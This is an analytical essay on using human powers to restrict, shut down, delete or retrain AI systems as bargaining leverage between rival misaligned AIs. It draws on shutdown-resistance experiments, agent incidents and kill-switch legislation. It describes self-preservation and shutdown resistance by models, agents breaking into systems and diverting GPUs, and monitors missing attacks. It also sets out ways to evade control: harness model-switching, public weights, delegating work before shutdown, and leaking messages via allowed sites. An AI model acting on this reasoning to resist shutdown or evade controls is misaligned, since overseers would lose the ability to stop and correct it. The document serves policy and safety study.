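# Human power to retrain, restrict or shut down AI systems as leverage between rival AIs

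## The situation and the terms it needs

Developers and governments can still stop an AI system, alter it, or take away the computers it runs on. Writers on AI safety mostly treat these powers as a last defence against a system that goes wrong. The same powers might also let people bargain with AI systems that pursue incompatible goals, because each system stands to gain or lose from what people do to the others.

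Suppose two companies each run a capable AI, called A and B. Both are misaligned, meaning that each reliably pursues goals its developers did not intend, and A's goals differ from B's. Each company can stop its own AI but not the other's. A government with authority over both companies may be able to order either AI stopped. What would A give to have B shut down, and what would B give to prevent it?

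In an invented example, A has a 20 per cent chance of achieving its goal while B runs and a 26 per cent chance if B is shut down, because the two compete for the same computers and the same influence over people. A would then give up anything less than six percentage points of its chance to have B shut down. B has a 20 per cent chance while it runs and perhaps 1 per cent once it is off, so it would give up as much as nineteen points to stay on, far more than A would give up to remove it. The order reverses if B has little chance of its own but stands in A's way. If B had only a 5 per cent chance while it ran and still 1 per cent once off, and A's chance rose from 20 to 50 per cent with B shut down, A would give up as much as thirty points and B no more than four.

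Neither AI has to offer money. *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists what a misaligned AI inside a company could offer instead. (A schemer is a misaligned AI that hides its aims for strategic reasons.) The list includes a demonstration of its own misalignment, the security holes it has found, and honest work on safety research that it had been sabotaging. A could presumably add whatever it knows about B. But A's own company cannot shut B down, so A has to get its offer to the government or B's company, whereas B may only need its operator and the government to keep doing nothing.

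### Terms

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, and deleting one copy does not affect the others. Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. The weights can do nothing without it, and the amount available limits how much work the model can do in a given time. Retraining is further training that changes a model's behaviour and possibly its goals, though it is much harder to tell whether the goals have changed.

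Restriction leaves a model running but limits its tools, network access, permissions or number of copies. Shutdown means stopping every running copy that the operator controls. The operator may then delete the weights or keep them, and if it keeps them, B can be run again. The operator is whoever can carry out one of these measures: a developer, a cloud host that rents out the machines, or a government acting through them. An uncontrolled copy is a working copy of a model on computers that its operator cannot reach. If B has one, B will keep running even if its company fully complies with a shutdown order.

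The remaining terms come from the study of bargaining. Leverage is the ability to make another party better or worse off in a way that changes what it will agree to. A company that can harm B but cannot change B's conduct by the prospect of that harm has power over B but no leverage. The disagreement point is what each party ends up with if they reach no agreement. A party makes a threat when it tells another what will happen if the other refuses, and gives an assurance when it says this will not happen if the other complies. An AI's independence is the share of its output that it could still produce without human cooperation. An AI faction is one or more AI systems acting towards shared goals in rivalry with others, so B and a thousand copies of B are a single faction as long as they all pursue the same goals.

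### Why a long-range goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

None of this requires an AI to have feelings or a survival instinct. In the Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says that inner experience doesn't matter as long as a system's behaviour responds to incentives. In this sense, saying that B "wants" something means that B's choices reliably tend towards it.

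Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates the argument for shutdown avoidance with a robot whose only aim is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot wins no games in any future where someone has unplugged it. A system that picks actions by their expected number of wins will therefore rank actions that keep it running above actions that do not, unless something else in its goals counts against them. The same reasoning applies to changing its goals. If an engineer made the robot want to play checkers as well, it would play less chess, which is a worse outcome by its current goal.

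Omohundro also describes an exception, which is probably the most useful part for bargaining. A system that expects to be destroyed may accept altered goals if they preserve some of its original ones. The chess robot would prefer to stay as it is, but would rather become a chess-and-checkers robot than be scrapped. Anyone who can both alter the robot and scrap it can therefore offer alteration as the alternative to scrapping.

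In this argument, staying on is only a means to the AI's goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) cites Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", but also describes how an AI can come to treat staying on as an end in itself. If people want the AI to shut down and it collects reward for each step towards shutting down, it can have a reason never to finish. The difference matters for bargaining, because if B stays on only to pursue its goal, it could in principle accept shutdown in return for somebody else carrying the goal forward, but that offer is worth nothing to B if its goal is to stay on.

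Philosophers disagree about how far the argument applies. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that we know nothing about an AI's desires, treats them as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices then become more likely than chance. Gallow finds that a rational AI would be biased towards acts that preserve its present desires, leave less to chance, or open up more choices later, but finds no comparable bias towards survival. An AI whose only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for spare resources or a better mind, and pursuing them would delay the milk. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to a formal result by Turner and colleagues, arguing that knowing what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

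*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that some goals give an AI reason to avoid shutdown without any general bias towards survival. If a goal requires the AI to keep operating for some time, then shutting it down sooner necessarily sets the goal back. That seems right, and A and B have such goals by stipulation. Gallow's result therefore bears much more on how likely anyone is to face AIs like A and B than on what the two would do. It also suggests that the prospect of retraining could influence a wider range of AIs than the prospect of shutdown, since the analysis supports a bias towards keeping one's desires but not a bias towards survival.

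Elliott Thornley made the argument more precise in 2024, and Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises his version in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In Thornley's version, an agent has a shutdown button that someone will press with some probability, which the agent can lower, raise or leave alone. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices, and cares about tampering with the button only for its consequences. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably act to prevent the button being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after a press.

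So in Thornley's model, an agent decides whether to resist by comparing two expected futures, and people who can change one of those futures can change its decision. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the law on halting AI systems, adds that agents in Thornley's theorems often interfere with the shutdown button even when they have to give something up to do so, and a bargainer needs the other side to be willing to give something up.

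Thorstad doubts that real systems must be like this. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something foul he finds on a walk but drops it when told to. This suggests that the dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked him to drop it. An AI may likewise have several goals at once, including respect for human wishes, and these may outweigh staying on.

The laboratory results partly fit both pictures. Thorstad reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent for o3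 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then found that resistance vanished in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. It also vanished when the models learned that they would be completely wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a long-range goal of its own would have had the most reason to resist in that last case. The likelier reading is that these models were trying to finish the maths, and that A and B, as described above, are a different sort of system from any in the test.

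### Where the idea comes from

The older source is a family of proposals to have untrusted AIs check one another. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish such a scheme around 1990. It appeared much later, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler claims that designers can make collusion among AIs fragile by using many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, limiting the channels between them, and arranging the work so that a single defector can make the collusion fail. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* explains a similar hope with the example of an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. If the candidates criticise each other, the child need only verify basic facts. Critics have long answered that AIs clever enough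 to be useful as checks on each other would rather ally against people. Yudkowsky uses decision theory to argue this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), and *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues it without decision theory.

Drexler's scheme assumes that one designer arranges all the systems. Nobody arranged A and B, which belong to separate companies and may have open channels to each other. The question here is what people can get by controlling whether each system continues to exist.

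More recent writing on deals with misaligned AIs comes closer to that question. Redwood Research considers a model that is too weak to seize power and expects stronger successors to replace it, and proposes paying it to help guard against them. The essay compares this to a coalition game in which the early AI can side with people or with the later AI. People have a large advantage in that game because they can negotiate now, while the later AI does not exist yet. They lose this advantage with A and B, because B already exists and can make A an offer of its own. But they can offer A action against a rival that is already running, which Redwood's early model could not receive in the same form.

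### Three questions that need separate answers

Discussions of human control over AI often fail to separate whether people can stop an AI, whether they would, and whether the prospect of being stopped changes what the AI does. Suppose that B's company controls every copy of B and could shut them all down today. It may still decline, because B earns most of its revenue or because customers would move to a competitor. *The Law of Stop* finds the same gap between being able to stop and choosing to stop in a proposal for AI systems that shut themselves down when they become dangerous. The proposal protects people only if developers then stop building stronger AI, which engineers cannot guarantee.

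Suppose instead that B's company is both able and willing to stop B. If B expects the same outcome however it behaves, it has no reason to change its behavior, so the company can stop B but cannot bargain with it. A might also make concessions to a government that cannot stop it, if A believes the government can. Removing B requires only ability and will, but using its removal as leverage over A or B also depends on what each of them believes and what alternatives it has.

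The evidence is indirect because nobody has observed the full situation. Part of it is bargaining theory, much of which comes from the study of war. Redwood borrows James Fearon's account of why rational parties fight when a settlement would leave both better off: they hold private information, they cannot bind themselves to their promises or, more rarely, they will not divide the thing in dispute. Written scenarios, such as Redwood's story of a misaligned model at a company in March 2028, are useful for checking whether a sequence of events is coherent, though the writer chooses the ending. Laboratory tests like the one by Schlatter and colleagues measure real models, but one at a time and with little at stake. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents went beyond the limits their operators had set and real operators had to decide what to switch off, but no rival AI was offering them anything.

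## What developers can do to an AI system, and what each measure takes from it

An operator who decides to act against B can narrow what B may do, give it fewer computers, stop it for a time, retrain it or delete it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list resources, continued operation and freedom of action as things an AI may come to value as means to its objective, depending on the system and its constraints. Cutting compute reduces the first, shutdown ends the second and restriction limits the third. Retraining changes the objective itself, so it can set back B's original goal even if the retrained model has more computers and wider permissions than B had.

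The table compares the measures. The speeds are rough estimates for an operator who has already decided to act.

| Measure | What B loses | Speed | Can anyone undo it? | Who must cooperate | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Freedom of action | Minutes | Yes | Whoever runs the agent; the developer, for all of B | Goals, weights, B's work for other customers |
| Less compute | Speed and number of copies | Minutes | Yes, apart from lost time | Developer or cloud host | Goals, weights, permissions |
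| Shutdown, weights kept | All activity for a time | Minutes to days | Yes, apart from lost time | Developer and every host | Weights, work already under way elsewhere |
| Deletion of weights | Any chance of return | Minutes to days | No | Everyone who holds a copy | Work already under way elsewhere |
| Retraining | Its goals, if the retraining works | Hours to weeks | Only with a saved copy of the old weights | Developer | Most abilities, any other copies of B |

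### Restriction

Many AI systems now work as agents. An agent combines a model with an ordinary program that passes text to the model and carries out the actions it selects, such as sending an email or running code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) defines agentic systems by this reliance on an underlying model. The program and the model often run on different companies' machines, so an operator can interrupt the agent at several points.

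The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on agentic AI security on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems acted without authorisation. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports the NCSC's advice that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC says that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, so operators also need controls that quickly restrict its network access and disconnect it from the machines that run its model. This is presumably because other processes may keep running after one is stopped, and any of them can continue for as long as the model responds. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* also reports a recommendation to keep the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the servers that run the model separate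 where possible. This lets an operator cut off one of them without disturbing the others.

The NCSC also sets four levels of network access for normal operation, listed in Heaton (2026), *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs its model. At level 4 the model runs inside the same closed environment as the agent, with no outside access. An operator could probably move an agent between the first few levels in minutes. This is convenient for bargaining, because each step is a small penalty or reward and a mistake does little harm.

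Restrictions can block less than they seem to. Heaton points out that an agent with permission only to read can still leak what it reads, for instance if a malicious web page contains instructions to put private data into the next address it visits. B could deliberately use the same method to send A a message, and the approved list of level 2 would prevent this only if A could not see traffic to anything on the list. The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of controls.

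The NCSC's controls are for organisations to use on the agents they run. If a bank cuts off an agent that uses B, B still works for every other customer. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT gets to shut down an AI built into software that a business buys. Neither can do much to B as a whole unless the vendor also developed it.

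Speed also depends on what triggers the restriction. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But when Anthropic ran its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight of them every time.

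Such failures matter a great deal if B's company says it will restrict B whenever B sabotages its work, because the company can penalize only the sabotage it detects. They hardly matter if the company agrees to restrict B in return for something from A, because that restriction doesn't depend on catching B doing anything.

### Compute

Cutting B's compute leaves its goals, weights and permissions unchanged, but fewer copies of it can run, or the same copies run for fewer hours. Whoever allocates the machines can make or reverse the cut in minutes, but this doesn't undo the work B has already done. The cut also works only if B can't get around it. The law firm Allens (2026) mentions a report by Alibaba researchers that an experimental agent called ROME diverted GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, during its own training.

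Computing time is probably the easiest of these things to offer an AI in return for cooperation. An operator can grant it by the hour and stop when the AI stops cooperating. In the deals that Redwood Research proposes, a foundation would hold money for the AI and could spend it on computing time for the AI to reflect on its values, or on running copies of the AI in a data centre with particular inputs.

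Moving chips from one rival to another can penalise the first and reward the second. Suppose a cloud host rents 50,000 chips to A's company and 50,000 to B's, has none to spare, and moves 10,000 from B to A. If output is proportional to chips, A can do 20 per cent more work and B 20 per cent less, so A now does 50 per cent more than B. If the host had bought 10,000 new chips for A instead, B would have lost no output, but A would still do 20 per cent more than B. That gap would harm B if the two were competing for influence over the same people, but not if B only needed to get a fixed amount of work done.

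Such a transfer requires someone who controls both allocations. B's company can take chips away from B, but it cannot give them to A without a deal with A's company, which is probably a competitor. A host that serves both could move the chips directly.

The effect of taking chips away also depends on what they were used for, because developers use much the same hardware to run a model, retrain it and train its successor. Taking chips from B's daily service sets B back, but taking them from the training of B's successor may help B.

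### Shutdown, and what happens to the weights

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that shutdown could be "trivially easy" at the scale of a building or a data centre, where it may mean cutting the power or blocking internet access. But large AI systems run across many machines, so shutting down one site may do little. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that businesses build important services to survive the loss of a data centre by moving traffic to another region and restarting copies of the model elsewhere. This can happen without B attempting to escape. To shut B down, the developer and every host that runs it have to act together, and switching off a shared data centre may also stop unrelated services, including other customers' trading and settlement systems.

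In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its own models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers in response to a US government order. The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check every user, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic's other models remained available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes, and the two disabled models returned to service after 19 days. Withdrawing a model from customers is less than a full shutdown, because the company can still run copies internally.

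It could return because Anthropic still had the weights. If B were shut down and its weights kept, B would also only be delayed. The delay could still be damaging, because A would keep working and might win before B returned. B would lose much less if its goal could wait.

Deletion is permanent, because training a new model on the same data would probably produce different weights and perhaps different goals. It requires the cooperation of everyone who has a copy, including cloud hosts and whoever looks after the backups. It also ends the operator's leverage over B, since the operator has nothing left to take from B or offer it.

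Stored weights, by contrast, give the operator something to use with both rivals. The operator can offer B a restart, and can point out to A that B might come back. A therefore has a reason to pay for deletion on top of shutdown, and B has a reason to pay for storage. (For its own models, Anthropic has publicly committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases for at least the lifetime of the company.)

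### Retraining

After successful retraining, a model with most of B's abilities still runs on B's computers and serves B's customers, but it works towards a different goal. This can be worse for B's original goal than deletion, because the retrained model competes for the same resources and people may use it against B's other plans. Deletion would leave B's role unfilled, at least for a while.

Retraining is also the slowest measure. A small adjustment may take hours, but a serious attempt to change a long-range goal takes longer because the developer must design the training, run it and test the result. Retraining requires the weights, substantial compute and skilled staff, so in most cases only the developer can do it. The developer can undo it only if it saved the old weights beforehand. In that case, the original B is in storage while another model does its job.

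We can compare retraining with the two kinds of shutdown by adding more invented numbers to the example of the two companies. The earlier figures for switching B off, a 1 per cent chance of success for B and 26 per cent for A, now apply to deletion. If the operator keeps the weights, there is a one-in-four chance that somebody runs B again, and if that happens, B's chance is 9 per cent and A's is 22. If retraining works and the developer deletes the old weights, B's original goal has a chance of half a per cent, and A has 21 per cent because the retrained model still competes with it.

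| What happens to B | Chance for B's goal | Chance for A's goal | Most B would give up to prevent it | Most A would give up to get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps running | 20% | 20% | – | – |
| Shutdown, weights kept | 3% | 25% | 17 points | 5 points |
| Deletion | 1% | 26% | 19 points | 6 points |
| Successful retraining | 0.5% | 21% | 19.5 points | 1 point |

On these numbers, B loses the most from being retrained, but A gains the least from it. People who wanted concessions from B would therefore do best to threaten retraining, while people who wanted concessions from A would do better to offer to delete B. If the operator were going to shut B down anyway, B would still give up to two points to have its weights kept, and A would give up to one point to have them deleted.

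The ranking depends heavily on whether the retraining works. If it had a 30 per cent chance of leaving B's goal intact, and B then had a 15 per cent chance of achieving that goal, B's overall chance would be 4.5 per cent. B would then prefer retraining to either kind of shutdown. It might also prefer retraining if the new goals kept part of the old one, as with Omohundro's chess robot that takes up checkers. A developer whose methods for changing goals are unreliable therefore has a weaker threat than it may think.

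### Public weights, cloud hosts and changes of provider

This section has so far assumed that B's operators can reach every copy of B. They cannot if the developer has published the weights, a step as hard to reverse as deleting them. The developer can still delete its own copy and close its own service, but an opinion piece in Gulf News points out that a provider's control over its own system does not automatically extend to versions that others run. Retraining B creates a new model but leaves the published copies unchanged.

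People with good intentions rely on this. While Hugging Face was investigating the break-in of July 2026, the hosted AI tools it tried refused to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Allens recounts that the company switched to a model with public weights on its own infrastructure. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain deploy advanced AI locally, as protection against a "foreign kill switch". Local deployment that protects a hospital or a ministry from a distant operator would protect B just as well.

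The remaining option is to restrict access to compute. Cloud hosts could each refuse to run B. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a US think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence, which could in principle stop a public model wherever it ran on such chips. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be made harder to circumvent, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Without a control of this kind, B's developer cannot offer to remove a public B in exchange for something from A. An uncontrolled copy of a secret model creates the same difficulty.

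A model that a cloud company hosts is a milder case. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) lists Anthropic's own services first and treats Fable 5's restoration on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds separately. Such a model has more than one operator. A host can stop the copies on its own machines, perhaps against the developer's wishes, but only the developer and the hosts together can stop every copy. A might therefore approach the host instead of B's company, especially if both AIs run on the same host's machines and the host wants A's business.

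An agent may also stay active by switching models. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the program around the model, which he calls the harness, can replace one model with another. If OpenAI cuts its connection, the harness can switch to Anthropic, then to a model in a private cloud, then to a Chinese one. Since a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit almost anywhere online, Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop it. That seems too strong, because a harness can do little without a model and would also stop if every provider within its reach refused its requests. It could still avoid those refusals by using a public model on a private machine.

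The effect of shutting down B depends on where B's goal is stored. If the goal is in B's weights, a harness that switches from B to A stops serving it, and A may gain B's tools and accounts. If the goal is in the harness's instructions and saved notes, it survives the change of model, and shutting down B achieves little. Real agents may well fall between these cases. B could leave detailed plans in the notes, and a model with quite different goals might carry them out as an ordinary task. To stop the agent, someone has to cut off the model, stop the harness and revoke its accounts.

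Stopping B may not stop work it has already passed on. In an example from Gulf News, an agent sends a payment instruction to another system, and stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction. A-Team Insight adds the examples of queued tasks and jobs the agent has launched, and recommends that operators be able to freeze the queues, revoke credentials and block access to connected services. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product, Agent Kill Switch, that blocks an agent's credentials in this way, and the company claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

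An AI that expects to be shut down has a reason to hand over as much work as it can beforehand. If this could raise B's chance of success after a shutdown from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the most B would give up to stay on would fall from 19 percentage points to 15. Limiting what B can set in motion while it runs therefore preserves some of the leverage its operators get from being able to stop it.

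### Replacement by a newer model

B can expect to be retired even if nobody threatens it, because developers routinely retire old models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes this to the cost and complexity of keeping them available to the public. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's explanation that the burden grows roughly in proportion to the number of models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, contrary to its usual practice, did not shut it down entirely. The Decoder notes that Anthropic made no similar commitment for future models.

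The early misaligned AI that Redwood Research describes can keep influence after its replacement only if a successor gains power and is willing to further its goals. The successor might happen to share those goals, but this is unlikely if training produces more or less random goals, and developers can make it less likely still by changing the training data between generations. The successor might reward the older AI for its help, but the two cannot agree on terms in advance. The older AI might also try to shape the successor's goals during training, but it would have to do so covertly, and even its own developers, who could work openly, failed to give it the goals they wanted.

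Replacement is therefore part of B's disagreement point. If B expects to be replaced in twelve months, shutting it down today takes away twelve months of work, and the threat of shutdown weakens as the date approaches. Meanwhile, an offer to keep B in service longer, or to delay its successor, becomes more valuable relative to what B has left. The prospect of replacement is already believable because developers replace models in the ordinary course of business. Removing it would be expensive, since B's developer would have to keep paying for an old model while its competitors released new ones.

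A is in the same position. Its successor may have different goals and become a rival too, so A gains from B's removal only while A stays in service, unless it can pass the advantage on.

This pressure probably affects weaker systems most. Redwood Research defines an early AI as one with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future, far below the 20 per cent in the example. It guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once AIs can do all of AI research and development, partly because people then lose oversight. An AI that does most of the work of training its successor also has more opportunity to pass on its goals, and if it succeeds, it loses much less by being replaced.

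## What governments can order, and through whom

A government that wants B stopped usually has to order B's developer or a cloud host to do it. The government needs legal authority to give the order, the company needs a mechanism that reaches B, and somebody at the company has to obey. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 worked even though its legal authority was doubtful.

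### The order against Claude Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter banned access by foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that both models were off by midnight. Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware.

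Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both sides of the dispute, which was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claims that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Anthropic replies that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. According to S&P Global, Commerce under secretary Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

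Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify a single company that it now needs a licence for some export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes such letters as fairly routine for chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence users from specified countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality.

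A deeper problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Commerce could argue that a foreign laboratory might copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on enough of the answers. The Harvard essay answers that the rules don't treat a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the code. A lawsuit along these lines was filed on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

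The order took effect quickly because Anthropic obeyed and because customers could reach the models only through services that would cut off their access. The R Street Institute objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as chips with serial numbers. That is a good objection for models with published weights, but a model that runs only on machines controlled by the developer and a few hosts has a similar chokepoint.

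A government may be able to take B out of service before any court has reviewed the order, but an order that lasts for years has to survive a legal challenge. This difference matters for bargaining because A would give up much more to have B out of service for years than for three weeks.

The government got something from Anthropic in return for lifting the order. DW reports that the company was to cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. Commerce had also eased the block in stages, first allowing access for named organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. The order gave the government leverage over Anthropic, but there is no sign that the prospect of it changed the models' behaviour.

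The government also treated competing models differently. It asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reports, but Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If the reports about Amazon are right, one company's demonstration helped to take another company's model off the market. A could try the same thing without being able to shut B down itself. It could look for a flaw in B's safeguards and have its own company show the flaw to the government. If the flaw were real, the government would have a legitimate reason to act, and A would still get what it wanted.

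### Proposed powers in the United States

The June order led to a stop despite its weak legal basis because Anthropic chose to comply, but that weakness could matter a great deal if B's company refused. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, would give the federal government explicit power to order a stop. It would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It would cover any company that operates such a system, offers it to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A large cloud host that sells access to B might therefore be covered as well as B's developer, but a business that runs B only for itself would not.

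These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off some or all users, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its compute, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count:

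- the system, or someone else, sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

A and B would both meet the last condition already, provided they act on their goals outside a test. The Secretary could therefore act against either, neither or both, and this discretion would make the power useful as leverage. But the Secretary must first establish that an incident occurred, and any order must be proportionate to it. Evidence from A that B was hiding its goals could be a lawful reason to shut down B, but A's willingness to do honest work would not be. B could supply the same kind of evidence about A,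 and a Secretary who had evidence against both would find it hard to explain sparing one of them.

The bill also requires the company to preserve the model's weights after an order. Homeland Security could use the bill to delay B but not to have B deleted, so it could not offer A the outcome worth most to A in the earlier example.

The company would carry out the order itself. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would get no direct access to the developer's servers but could check compliance afterwards through audits and inspections. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned $10 billion a year from B, or about $27 million a day, it might find paying the fine cheaper than switching B off. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could sue for appropriate relief,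 presumably including a court order to comply.

The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and Tom's Hardware notes that an identical event would apparently not trigger the emergency power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others. A misaligned AI that its developer uses only internally could fall outside the bill on both grounds. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the current Congress.

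Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy sought unanimous consent to fast-track the bill, and Senator Rand Paul objected (News, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection blocked only the fast track. Separate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Kennedy's bill would help ensure that a working switch exists, but the government could not threaten to use it, so A would have to make its offer to B's company.

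California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order did not require a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

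The resulting report recommends that state officials be able to order an immediate halt if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and withdraw the order once the danger has passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as one for cases where a company refuses to contain its own system. The recommendations are not binding until the state legislature acts, and its members could propose new bills from 7 December.

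These safeguards would make the power harder to abuse but less useful in a bargain with A. If B stopped being dangerous, California could not keep it shut down, even if A was still cooperating. The power would work better as leverage over B, because B could get the order lifted by removing the danger.

The Californian recommendations also include a power to limit the use of AI to design its own successors, which Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists beside the shutdown power. B might care a great deal about such a limit, which would leave B in service but reduce its chance to shape its successor.

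### When the rivals answer to different governments

A government's power over B depends on what is on its territory. If B's developer is there, one order can remove B from users everywhere, as the Commerce order did with Fable 5. If only a data centre is there, the government can stop the copies of B that run in it, but the developer may move the work abroad. If only customers are there, the government can close its market to B.

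The European Union is mostly in the last position with American models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such a request with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. B's company could comply fully and keep running B elsewhere. The company would lose European revenue, but B might lose much less, since the company could use the freed chips to serve other customers or run more copies of B internally.

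Suppose A's developer is American and B's is Chinese. Washington can threaten to shut A down, but it can't offer B's removal, which is what A most wants from it. At most it can cut B off from American customers, hosts and chips. Beijing's position is the same with A and B reversed. Unless the two governments act together, each can punish the AI on its own territory severely but reward it only weakly. Each also has a reason to be lenient with that AI, because stopping it may give the other country an advantage.

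If both developers are in the United States, a single government can make each AI an offer to act against the other. The rivalry therefore probably gives the most leverage when both AIs are in the same country, although a conflict between AIs in different countries may be more dangerous.

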